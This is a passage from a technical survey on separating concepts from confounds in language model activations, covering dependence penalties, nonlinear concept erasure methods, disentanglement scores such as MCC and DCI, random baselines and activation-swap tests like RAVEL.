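Bias severity is the share of the judge's consistent preferences that favour the machine translation. It was 14.2% with the cross-covariance penalty, 13.8% with HSIC and 21.5% with an orthogonality penalty. HSIC raised latency to 2.8 times the baseline, and cross-covariance raised it to 1.2 times. Zhang and colleagues attribute orthogonality's poor result to complex, nonlinear correlations, but cross-covariance can't detect those either, so the gap between orthogonality and cross-covariance must have another cause.

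Zhu and colleagues proved that HSIC with the usual bandwidth can reduce to a sum of squared covariances in high dimensions, so the two penalties may have measured almost the same thing. Their near tie therefore doesn't show that nonlinear dependence was absent. Bias severity also describes the judge's behaviour, and a judge can become less biased without a clean split between $z_r$ and $z_b$. In an ablation without the training task that puts signs of translation into $z_b$, the penalty still reduced bias severity to 5.3%, compared with 3.1% with all the components. Without that task, it is unclear what $z_r$ was being separated from.

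An adversary is a second network trained to predict the confound from the representation, while the first network is trained to make that prediction fail. The penalty becomes conditional on the concept if the adversary also receives the concept's label and the loss counts only how much it improves on predicting the confound from that label alone. The two networks have opposing objectives, which can make training unstable, and one adversary's failure to predict the confound is only weak evidence that another would fail.

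Shrinking a representation lowers several of these penalties, including those based on covariance or on HSIC with a fixed bandwidth, without removing any information. Prediction error limits this shrinkage for a single probe, but an encoder followed by a flexible decoder can shrink its output freely. The usual remedy is to normalise the representation before computing the penalty.

### When the labels always agree

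All these methods need separate labels for the confound. If the concept and the confound agree on every labelled example, a different kind of penalty can at least produce a candidate probe for each. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn used such a penalty to train several classifiers, or heads, on one shared network. Every head must fit the labelled data, but the loss also penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled data from the setting where the classifier will be used. Another term keeps each head's predicted class proportions realistic, because a head that always gives the same answer would also have zero mutual information with the others. They then used a few new labels to choose which head to keep.

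In the running example, suppose the labels agree on all labelled examples but are crossed in the unlabelled data. One head can read $a$ and the other $b$. Both fit the labels, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.998, and their predictions are independent on the unlabelled data. But if the labels agree on 90% of the unlabelled examples, $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.51, and the penalty discourages the correct pair of heads, just as a marginal penalty discourages the clean probe. The method therefore needs unlabelled data in which the two properties vary nearly independently, which a researcher can't check directly without labels.

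Unlabelled rival trials alone wouldn't be enough for a truth probe trained only on the ally trials in Jayabahu's game. In rival trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so one determines the other and the mutual information between the two correct heads is as high as it can be. An even mix of ally and rival trials would make the truth and the prescribed answer independent.

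### Obliviator

The same kind of penalty can be used to learn a new representation for any later probe, instead of to train a single probe. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents an iterative two-step method, Obliviator, designed to remove a property, such as gender, so thoroughly that nonlinear classifiers can't recover it.

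In the first step, a small network called an encoder turns the current representation $x_i$ into a new one, $z$, by minimising

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,s) - \tau_1\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x_i) - \tau_2\mathrm{HSIC}(z,h) - \tau_3\mathrm{HSIC}(z,c)$$

The first term removes the unwanted property $s$. The others preserve dependence on the current representation $x_i$, the original activation $h$ and the concept $c$. The weights $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ are 0.05, 0.02 and 4 for the BiasBios biographies, where $s$ is gender and $c$ is occupation. An unsupervised version drops the term for $c$ and sets $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ to 0.1 and 0.05. Akbari and colleagues keep the terms for $x_i$ and $h$ even when they have concept labels, because HSIC adds many forms of dependence into one number and training may lose the weaker ones.

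The second step makes the surviving information easier for the next encoder to find. It computes a set of nonlinear features of $z$ and looks for combinations of them that covary strongly with what should be kept but not at all with $s$. Let $C_x$, $C_h$, $C_c$ and $C_s$ be the matrices of covariances between the features of $z$ and those of $x_i$, $h$, $c$ and $s$. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span every combination with zero covariance with $s$, that is, $C_sQ=0$. The best combinations are $Qv$, where $v$ solves the eigenvalue problem

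$$Q^\top\left(C_x^\top C_x + \tau_h C_h^\top C_h + \tau_c C_c^\top C_c\right)Q\,v = \mu v$$

The solutions with the largest eigenvalues $\mu$ define the next representation, $x_{i+1}$, and the cycle repeats. Zero covariance with these features doesn't ensure independence, because the next encoder or a probe could combine them nonlinearly. The next round therefore still needs the HSIC term.

After the best earlier methods were applied to BERT activations, a classifier could still predict gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common class. Obliviator brought this margin close to zero on all three data sets. A single encoder trained with the same loss never achieved full erasure, whether it had one hidden layer or four.

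How much accuracy is lost depends heavily on how the labels are correlated. Akbari and colleagues erased dialect, the data set's proxy for race, from representations of tweets and measured how well a classifier could still predict sentiment. In the most skewed version of the data set, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy before erasure and after accuracy at predicting dialect had fallen to 55%.

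| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to biased estimates of HSIC from skewed samples, but part of the loss would remain even with a perfect estimate. No prediction that is independent of dialect can exceed 70% accuracy on the most skewed data, by the same argument that gave the 60% limit above. The penalty measures dependence on dialect without conditioning on sentiment, so it removes any information about sentiment that is shared with dialect in the sample.

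### Reconstruction with an HSIC penalty

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replaced Obliviator's preservation terms with reconstruction. An encoder $e$ compresses the activation into a code $z=e(h)$ of 512 numbers, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds the activation from the code and the label of the property to be removed:

$$\mathcal L = E\left[\lVert h-d(z,s)\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,s)$$

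The decoder receives $s$ separately, so the code doesn't have to include it. Reconstruction is also a better target than a high HSIC between $z$ and $h$, because HSIC depends on the kernel and can rise when information is lost.

Their main theorem assumes that the activation is $h=g(u,s)$, where $u$ is everything apart from $s$, different pairs $(u,s)$ always give different activations, and $u$ is independent of $s$. If reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is independent of $s$, then $z$ carries as much information about $h$ as any representation independent of $s$ can. For discrete variables, the proof is short:

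1. Since $h$ determines both $z$ and $s$, $I(h;z) = I(s;z) + I(h;z\mid s)$.
2. Independence makes the first term zero, which leaves $I(h;z) = H(h\mid s) - H(h\mid z,s)$.
3. Perfect reconstruction makes $H(h\mid z,s)$ zero, and no representation can do better than that.
4. Once $s$ is fixed, $h$ and $u$ determine each other, so $I(h;z) = H(u\mid s) = H(u)$.

If reconstruction is imperfect, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, and recovering $u$ from the activation and $s$ magnifies errors by at most a factor $L$, then $u$ can be recovered from $z$ and $s$ with a mean squared error of at most $L^2\varepsilon$, whether or not $z$ is independent of $s$.

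The guarantee does not ensure that a concept can be read from the code alone. Let $u$ and $s$ be two fair coin tosses, and let the code be their exclusive-or. The code is independent of $s$, and the decoder can combine it with $s$ to recover $u$ and rebuild the activation perfectly. Both conditions hold, but the code alone reveals nothing about $u$. Simai and colleagues rule out such cases in their theorem on steering by assuming that no relabelling of $u$ leaves its distribution unchanged. A balanced two-valued concept violates that assumption, because swapping its values leaves its distribution unchanged. A probe could read occupation from their trained codes without the gender label, so this failure evidently didn't happen there.

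A more practical concern is that the assumption that $u$ and $s$ are independent may not hold. In the prompts Simai and colleagues used to study toxicity, topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing toxicity completely would therefore also remove some information about the topic.

They simulated this problem with three independent Gaussian factors, $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a property $s$ with four equally common classes. The class depended on which quarter of its distribution the following score fell in:

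$$\alpha u_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\times\text{noise}$$

The theorem's assumption holds at $\alpha=0$, and the factor $u_0$ determines $s$ at $\alpha=1$. A fixed network mixed the factors and $s$ into 16 coordinates. Simai and colleagues trained a new encoder and decoder for each value of $\alpha$, using 6,000 examples and a penalty weight of 50.

At every value of $\alpha$, a nonlinear probe's accuracy on $s$ stayed close to chance, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ remained almost perfectly recoverable. The code gradually lost $u_0$ as $\alpha$ increased, but kept most of it up to $\alpha=0.5$. If $u_0$ is the concept and $s$ the confound, a marginal penalty therefore removes information about the concept the researcher wants to read, while preserving the other factors. The running example's correlation of 0.8, treated as a value of $\alpha$, is well above the range in which the code kept most of $u_0$.

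On the biographies, both methods brought gender accuracy close to 53.7%, the accuracy of always guessing "male". The table compares their occupation accuracy at about the same gender accuracy. Each range for Obliviator runs from the result of its unsupervised version to that of its supervised version, while Simai and colleagues' method never uses occupation labels.

| Activations from | Gender accuracy | Occupation, Simai and colleagues | Occupation, Obliviator |
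|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, occupation accuracy on BERT was 80.5%. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each setting. The Llama comparison also stops well short of full erasure. On tweets, their method matched supervised Obliviator in one task and beat it in another when little information about dialect remained.

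Both methods penalize marginal dependence on gender, and neither paper tests a penalty conditional on occupation. Someone who wants a fair representation may want to remove all information about gender, even if some information about occupation is lost. But when the aim is to test whether a probe captures occupation, part of that loss is damage to the concept itself. Replacing $\mathrm{HSIC}(z,s)$ with its average within occupations would avoid the unnecessary damage, though it would require enough men and women in each occupation.

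### Choosing the weight

A sensible weight depends on the units, the kernel and the fitting loss, so weights don't carry over between methods. Erogullari and colleagues tried weights from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$ and found that those between $10^{-4}$ and 1 gave perpendicular directions and a slightly higher AUROC than no penalty. Much larger weights sharply lowered the AUROC. The researchers suggest stopping training when the AUROC falls below a set threshold.

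Simai and colleagues used validation data to select a penalty weight of 5. With BERT activations, weights of 0.1 to 0.5 kept occupation accuracy at 76% to 77%. At a weight of 5, occupation accuracy was 72.3% and gender accuracy was 54.7%, and higher weights removed little more gender information. Training for 500 passes through the data instead of 200 had a similar effect, reducing gender accuracy from 60.4% to 54.7% and occupation accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%. A comparison of two penalties should therefore show the whole trade-off curve, since a single point may reflect the weight or the length of training more than the penalty.

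None of these criteria would find the clean probe in the running example. In the first table, the AUROC on all examples is highest with little or no penalty. The lowest correlation with the confound and the highest AUROC on conflict examples both select $a-0.8b$. Only the AUROC on crossed data peaks at the clean probe. A researcher can estimate this AUROC by weighting the four combinations equally, using validation examples not used in training. With a conditional penalty and accurate labels, the penalty weight needs less careful tuning, because setting it too high does much less harm than setting it too low.

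### Testing what remains

A low penalty at the end of training is poor evidence of independence, because the network has learned to reduce that specific estimate on the training examples. It may still encode the confound in a form that the kernel or adversary can't detect. The basic check is to freeze the trained network, train new nonlinear probes for the confound, and score them on held-out data.

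Testing with one kind of probe isn't enough to show that a property has been removed. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single four-layer encoder without the eigenvalue step, neural-network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow Gaussian kernel recovered the property with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks also reached about 80% after the eigenvalue step was used to reduce the number of dimensions, so the information had been present before, in a form that was hard for them to learn.

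Simai and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in one of their tweet data sets. Always guessing the most common dialect is right 50.1% of the time. A four-layer network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0%, and a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest examples 57.3%.

The researchers detected remaining dependence more clearly with permutation tests. They computed HSIC between the code and dialect on 20 separate held-out samples of each size, and counted how often the test rejected independence at the 5% level. If the code were independent of dialect, about one test in 20 would reject.

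| Data set | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of other users | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

With the original BERT activations, all 20 tests rejected independence even at 1,000 examples. Erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on the first data set and 67 on the second, so the remaining dependence is weak but not zero. Tests on only 1,000 examples did not detect it. These tests also use the same kind of measure as the training penalty. A Gaussian kernel can miss nonlinear dependence in a code with 512 coordinates, so even if none of the 20 tests had rejected independence, the result would need support from different kernels or probes.

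A transformation can also hide information without destroying it. Simai and colleagues tested a simpler method, MiMiC, which adjusts the activations so that toxic prompts have the same mean and covariance as non-toxic ones. This lowered the accuracy of new toxicity probes from 86.8% to 71.3%. But the adjustment is invertible, and accuracy rose to 84.9% once the researchers undid it. Their own method passes the activation through a smaller code and has no such inverse. New probes reached 77.1% accuracy after it, which is lower than the 84.9% available to anyone who knows how to undo MiMiC.

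For a conditional penalty, the new probes and permutation tests should be used to test for dependence between the score and the confound within each concept class. Chance accuracy on the confound is the wrong standard because even the clean probe's score predicts the confound.

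## Scoring recovered factors against known labels

New probes can show that a representation still contains the confound, but not which coordinates hold it. If every example has a label for each factor of interest, a researcher can compare factors with coordinates directly. Unlike total correlation, this comparison can distinguish two independent factors from a rotated mixture of them. Researchers developed most scores for this comparison for image codes and simulated data, where they know the true factors because they chose them.

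### Four scores and a worked example

Suppose the concept $c$ and the confound $s$ are independent ±1 labels, and a code mixes them without noise:

$$x_1 = c + 0.5s, \qquad x_2 = 0.5c + s$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each factor with a single coordinate. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) gives the steps:

1. Compute the correlation between every factor and every coordinate, ignoring signs. Here $c$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.25} = 0.89$ with $x_1$ and 0.45 with $x_2$. For $s$ the values are reversed.
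2. Find the one-to-one matching with the highest total. Here $c$ goes with $x_1$ and $s$ with $x_2$.
3. Average the matched correlations, which gives an MCC of 0.89.

An MCC of 1 means that the code recovers the factors up to their order, scale and sign. Transformations of single coordinates leave the score unchanged only if they are linear, although *ICE-BeeM* describes it as unaffected by such transformations in general. For example, the cube of a standard Gaussian factor has a correlation of just 0.77 with the factor. Rank correlation avoids this problem, since it is 1 for any increasing function.

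*Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) describes a looser version, weak MCC, which first finds the linear map that best aligns the code with the factors. Weak MCC is 1 for any invertible linear mix of the factors, including this one.

$R^2$ is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the whole code explains, averaged over factors. It is 1 for the mixed code, because $c = (4x_1 - 2x_2)/3$ and $s = (4x_2 - 2x_1)/3$. With a linear regression, a perfect $R^2$ means the code recovers the factors up to a linear mix. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) therefore uses MCC to test whether single factors are recovered and $R^2$ to test whether a subspace is.

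*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) calls MCC more conservative than $R^2$, on the grounds that $\text{MCC} \le R \le R^2$. The second inequality is reversed for values between 0 and 1, so MCC can exceed $R^2$.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed the three DCI scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a regressor to predict each factor from the whole code and record $R_{ij}$, the importance of coordinate $i$ for factor $j$. For a linear regressor, this is the absolute weight after scaling all variables to variance 1. With $K$ factors, the disentanglement of coordinate $i$ is

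$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}$$

The disentanglement score $D_i$ of coordinate $i$ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score $D$ is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each coordinate's share of the total importance. Completeness is calculated the same way for each factor, and is 1 if each factor depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness measures how well the regressors predict the factors.

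In the mixed code, $x_1$ has twice as much weight as $x_2$ in predicting $c$, and half as much in predicting $s$. Two-thirds of its importance therefore goes to $c$ and one-third to $s$:

$$D_1 = 1 + \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 = 0.08$$

The same holds for $x_2$, so both disentanglement and completeness are 0.08, although informativeness is perfect.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) considers a code that has as many coordinates as factors and scores 1 on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It proves that such a code recovers the scaled factors up to order and sign if the regressors are linear, and up to order and an invertible function of each factor if they are nonlinear. The nonlinear result also requires that a coordinate's importance be zero only when the regressor ignores that coordinate. Some popular importance measures don't guarantee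 this, because the importance of a coordinate that helps on some examples and hurts on others can average out to zero.

The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, needs no regressor. For each factor $z_k$, it compares the two coordinates that share the most information with it:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_k \frac{I(x_{\text{first}};z_k) - I(x_{\text{second}};z_k)}{H(z_k)}$$

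The gap is 0 for the mixed code because $x_1$ and $x_2$ each take four distinct values that determine both labels. Replacing $x_2$ with random noise raises the gap to 1, since $x_1$ is then the only coordinate with information about either label. The gap therefore tests whether each factor is encoded in a single coordinate, but that coordinate may also encode other factors.

The next table compares this mixed code with two codes that keep the labels separate. One is the labels themselves, and the other is the noisy coordinates $a$ and $b$ from the running example. The regressions are linear and unpenalised, and the sample is unlimited.

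| Code | Correlation of $c$ and $s$ | MCC | $R^2$ | Disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no noise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate, no noise | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Mixed, no noise | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mixed, no noise | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Separate, noisy ($a$ and $b$) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Separate, noisy ($a$ and $b$) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

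MCC is higher for the mixed code than for the noisy separate one because both noise and mixing lower MCC. Disentanglement ranks the codes correctly when the labels are independent. When they are correlated, the noisy separate code's score falls to 0.10, barely above the mixed code's 0.08. The regression for $c$ uses information about $b$, just as the least-squares probe did, and this lowers the score as if the code itself were mixed. A confounded probe can therefore give a clean representation a low disentanglement score.

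### Early objections

In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke gave counterexamples to several scores. In one, each of 11 coordinates gives 80% of its importance to its own factor and 2% to each of the other ten. The disentanglement score is 0.6, because spreading the remaining 20% evenly raises the entropy. In another, one coordinate captures its factor perfectly while the second has little importance for any factor. The disentanglement score is 0.957, although the code hardly captures the second factor. The mutual information gap passed both of their tests, but they designed those tests around whether each factor has its own coordinate. The gap can also be well below 1 for a perfect code when labels are correlated.

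The score also depends on the choice of regressor. Eastwood and Williams scored the same variational autoencoder code at 0.67 with a lasso regression and 0.86 with a random forest. The gap was larger in *DCI-ES*, where the raw pixels of robot-arm photographs scored 0.84 with a random forest and 0.22 with a small neural network. Locatello and colleagues trained boosted trees on 10,000 examples, far more than many studies of language models have.

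In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) reviewed the main scores and noted that all assume the factors are independent. Real data often violates this assumption. For example, the colour of a fruit depends on its type. They also questioned whether each factor should have only one coordinate. An angle stored as a single number jumps from 360 degrees to 0, but its sine and cosine change smoothly.

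A representation that mixes factors can still be good. Eastwood and colleagues used linear probes to compare 30 image representations on new tasks. Performance had a correlation of 0.96 with explicitness, a measure of how simple a probe can be and still extract the factors, but was much less closely related to disentanglement or completeness.

### Tests on constructed codes

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians*, tested the scores on codes that they built by hand, so that training couldn't affect the results. Some codes copied each factor into its own coordinate, sometimes through a nonlinear function. Others mixed the factors, left some out, spread each one over several coordinates or contained only random numbers. The researchers proposed four properties that a good score should have:

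- For a fixed encoder, the score doesn't change when the factors become more correlated.
- The score is 1 if the code keeps every independently varying factor, and lower if it loses one.
- Extra coordinates don't change the score if the code recovers the factors equally well.
- A code that contains no information about the factors scores about 0.

None of the scores they examined had all four. This matters for published results because, of 62 surveyed papers on causal representation learning and related methods, 25 relied on MCC, nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI.

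#### Correlated factors

For two equally mixed factors with correlation $\rho$, where each coordinate contains its own factor plus $\varepsilon$ times the other, the calculation by Joshi and colleagues gives

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, as in the worked example, MCC is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.98 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.999 at 0.99, although the code is equally mixed in each case. As the factors become nearly identical, any mix of them resembles both, so MCC approaches 1, the score of a perfect code. MCC is lowest, at 0.87, when the correlation is −0.5, and it approaches 1 again as the correlation nears −1. In simulations, MCC was more inflated when there were more factors.

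Disentanglement distinguished separate from mixed codes better, but fell to nearly zero under even moderate mixing. A low score could therefore show that a code was mixed, but not whether it was slightly mixed or beyond repair. The mutual information gap had the opposite fault to MCC. With five or more factors, its score for perfectly separate codes fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

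Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated factors because it didn't change with the correlation. But it stayed perfect for both the separate and the mixed code. $R^2$ can show that the concept and the confound are both recoverable, but not that they are separate, so it doesn't replace the other scores for measuring separation. Test data with crossed labels is a better solution when available.

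*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis* (2025) proposes an alternative called T-MEX, which starts with a list of the factors each coordinate is supposed to measure. It tests which factors each coordinate depends on and counts the disagreements with the list. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations, T-MEX correctly gave separate codes nearly the best possible result at every correlation. But it had trouble with missing factors and extra coordinates, and it couldn't produce a result for the smallest samples.

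#### Missing factors

Joshi and colleagues' version of MCC averages only over matched pairs, so a code that perfectly copied one of ten independent factors and discarded the other nine scored 1. $R^2$ for the same code was about 0.1, as it should be. When the discarded factor was the cube of one that the code kept, $R^2$ from a nonlinear regression correctly stayed near 1.

No score handled every kind of redundancy. $R^2$ fell when a discarded factor depended jointly on two others that the code kept, even though no information was lost. Disentanglement is an unreliable sign of missing factors. Joshi and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, it stays at 1 when independent factors are missing, because no coordinate has any importance for predicting them, although it did fall in their finite-sample simulations. Informativeness measures the loss directly, so it is worth reporting alongside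 disentanglement.

#### More coordinates than factors

A code with many coordinates can look less mixed than it is. Joshi and colleagues encoded five independent factors in coordinates that were each a linear mixture of the factors, and varied the number of coordinates. The disentanglement score was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many coordinates as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many, although every coordinate still mixed several factors. This is probably because, among 50 random mixtures of five factors, a few will happen to be close to a single factor. A regressor can use those few and ignore the rest, which then have almost no weight in the score.

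MCC was instead too low when the code represented each factor by several coordinates. It was about 0.85 when the code contained the sine and cosine of each factor, and about 0.65 when it contained ten coordinates per factor, each active over a different range of values. The factors were recoverable in both cases, but MCC matches only one coordinate to each factor. Disentanglement stayed close to 1 because no coordinate represented more than one factor.

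Of the codes with more coordinates than factors, the only ones on which every score worked well were those with plain, rescaled copies of the factors. For other larger codes, Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting several scores and comparing them with those of a code that has as many coordinates as factors. This advice matters for sparse autoencoders, which typically have thousands of features but few labelled factors. This report covers their MCC and DCI results alongside the intervention tests.

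#### Random codes

Joshi and colleagues also scored codes that contained only random numbers, with as many coordinates as factors. The reported MCC was about 0.3 when there were ten times as many examples as coordinates, 0.83 when there were twice as many, and about 0.95 when the numbers were equal.

MCC is positive for noise because it selects the best match for each factor. With $n$ examples, the correlation between two unrelated variables is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. The chance that its absolute value exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $m$ coordinates, the expected number above $t$ is therefore at most about $m e^{-nt^2/2}$, which falls to 1 when

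$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\log m}{n}}$$

The best of the $m$ coordinates will have about this correlation with a factor by chance. If there are many more coordinates than factors, each factor can be paired with one of its best matches without using another factor's match, so the average correlation is about the same and gives an approximate floor for MCC. The logarithm is natural.

In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, $2\log m$ is 16.6. The floor is 0.29 with 200 examples, 0.24 with 300 and 0.18 with 500, and it falls to 0.1 at about 1,660. These figures assume independent coordinates. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, which leaves fewer distinct chances of a good match and tends to lower the floor.

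The formula gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 examples, well below the reported 0.83. Even 0.48 is slightly too high, because the average would be about 0.42 if each of the ten factors could be matched to its best coordinate, including one already matched to another factor. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximation and to the wider spread of correlations in small samples, but neither could nearly double the score. Their reported values are closer to $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0.32, 0.71 and 1 for the three ratios. This is roughly the correlation a linear regression on noise achieves on the examples used to fit it. A fitting step before the matching, as in weak MCC, could explain the pattern.

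Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of coordinates exceeds a tenth of the number of examples. But in their formula, the floor depends on more than this ratio. With twice as many examples as coordinates, the floor is 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 0.05 for 4,096. Calculating a baseline for the actual sample and code is safer than applying a fixed ratio.

$R^2$ stayed near zero for random codes because Joshi and colleagues computed it on held-out examples, where fitting noise doesn't help. Disentanglement was moderately inflated with few examples. A lasso regression may select a few coordinates by chance, each for a different factor, and the score measures how importance is divided, not how accurate the predictions are. Held-out informativeness would be close to zero, which would reveal the problem.

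### What a random baseline adds

For a random-encoder baseline, the researcher replaces the code with random numbers and recomputes the score, keeping the same labels and the same numbers of examples and coordinates. Repeating this gives the range of scores to expect from chance. With 4,096 coordinates and 300 examples, random numbers would give an MCC of about 0.24, so an MCC of 0.30 is only about 0.06 above chance.

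Shuffling the real activations among the examples, as in a permutation test, is often better because it preserves the correlations among coordinates. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffling on a related problem, where similarity scores between two networks are above zero by chance and tend to rise with the networks' width. The size of this effect depends on the score and on how researchers preprocess the activations, so estimating it directly is more reliable than using one formula for every case.

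A random baseline corrects only for chance. Its MCC is zero with unlimited data, but the mixed code in the worked example still scores 0.98 when the labels have a correlation of 0.8. A second useful comparison is the real code's score after a random rotation. A rotation preserves everything a linear regression can extract, so $R^2$ stays the same and any fall in MCC or disentanglement comes from losing the original axes. If the rotated code scores just as well, the original score is not evidence that those axes separate the factors.

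Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, $R^2$ and disentanglement all reliable when the factors are independent, the code has as many dimensions as there are factors, and there are enough examples. In most of their five-factor tests, MCC settled by about 100 examples, while disentanglement needed at least 500. But their constructed codes don't cover discrete factors, and most concept and confound labels for probes are binary. We also can't tell from binary labels whether a coordinate tracks finer differences within a class, such as how toxic a comment is, so even a perfect score shows only that the labels were recovered, not necessarily the properties behind them.

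## Testing separation by changing activations

A model can hold two properties in separate coordinates even if changing one also changes what the model does with the other. In the running example with crossed labels, $a$ carries only the concept and $b$ only the confound. Suppose the later layers use $a$ as evidence for the concept, but $b + 0.5a$ as evidence for the confound. The two concept classes differ by 2 in $a$, and adding 2 to $a$ raises the evidence for the confound by 1, half as much as changing the confound itself would. The total correlation between $a$ and $b$ is still zero and their disentanglement score is still 1, because both measures describe the activations and not how the model uses them.

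Finding this kind of overlap requires an intervention. Researchers mostly use three, where $h$ is the activation and $P$ projects onto a chosen subspace:

- Steering adds a vector, giving $h + \alpha v$.
- Erasure removes the part of the activation in the subspace, giving $h - Ph$, or uses an oblique projection such as LEACE.
- A swap replaces that part with its value from another input, giving $h + P(h' - h)$.

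They then measure both the property they meant to change and the properties that should have stayed the same. A swap always replaces part of the activation with a value that occurs on real text, whereas steering can push an activation far beyond its normal range.

### RAVEL's two requirements

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned swaps into a benchmark. It covers five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. To test a subspace meant to hold a city's continent, they replace that part of the activation for "Paris" with its value for "Tokyo". The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still say that people in Paris speak French. The score averages these two requirements:

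$$\text{Cause} = P(\text{the target attribute takes the second entity's value})$$

$$\text{Iso} = \text{average over the other attributes of } P(\text{the answer stays the same})$$

The table gives the average of Cause and Iso for Llama2-7B, in per cent.

| Part of the activation swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
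| Subspace from an adversarially trained linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Subspace trained for Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained for Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50% on questions the model already answers correctly, because it would fail Cause completely and satisfy Iso perfectly. The sparse autoencoder and the probe therefore did little or no better than leaving the model alone. The autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, which put it at a further disadvantage. The best method's lead is unsurprising, since it trained on the same two requirements that the benchmark scores, but the lead carried over to new entities and prompts.

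That method could separate a city's language from its continent, but even it couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with those last two pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model.

### Four concepts with adjustable correlation

RAVEL's attributes are related as they are in the world. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead generated sentences so that they could control the correlation between concepts. A grammar produced 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They varied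 the correlation between positive sentiment and science from 0 to 1 by selecting among the training sentences. In the test sentences, all four concepts varied independently.

The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed fixed. Only the methods for reading them, supervised probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder, used the correlated sentences. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences.

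Probes had a much higher mean correlation coefficient (MCC) than any autoencoder. Mueller and colleagues picked each feature on the training sentences and scored it on the test sentences, so picking the best of many features by chance did not inflate the scores. Most methods, including the probes, deteriorated when the correlation between the two labels rose above 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders held steady until the correlation reached 1, when no example distinguishes the two labels.

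The running example suggests why the damage might grow quickly at high correlations. Its least-squares probe puts half as much weight on the confound's coordinate as on the concept's at a correlation of 0.5, but twice as much at 0.9. The correlation at which the damage starts to grow quickly will vary with the noise and the concepts. When Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, the probes' scores fell sharply only once the correlation reached 0.9.

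The autoencoders scored high on disentanglement and informativeness but low on completeness. Most features seemed to track one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When a probe could use only a limited number of features, its performance typically didn't begin to level off until it had at least ten.

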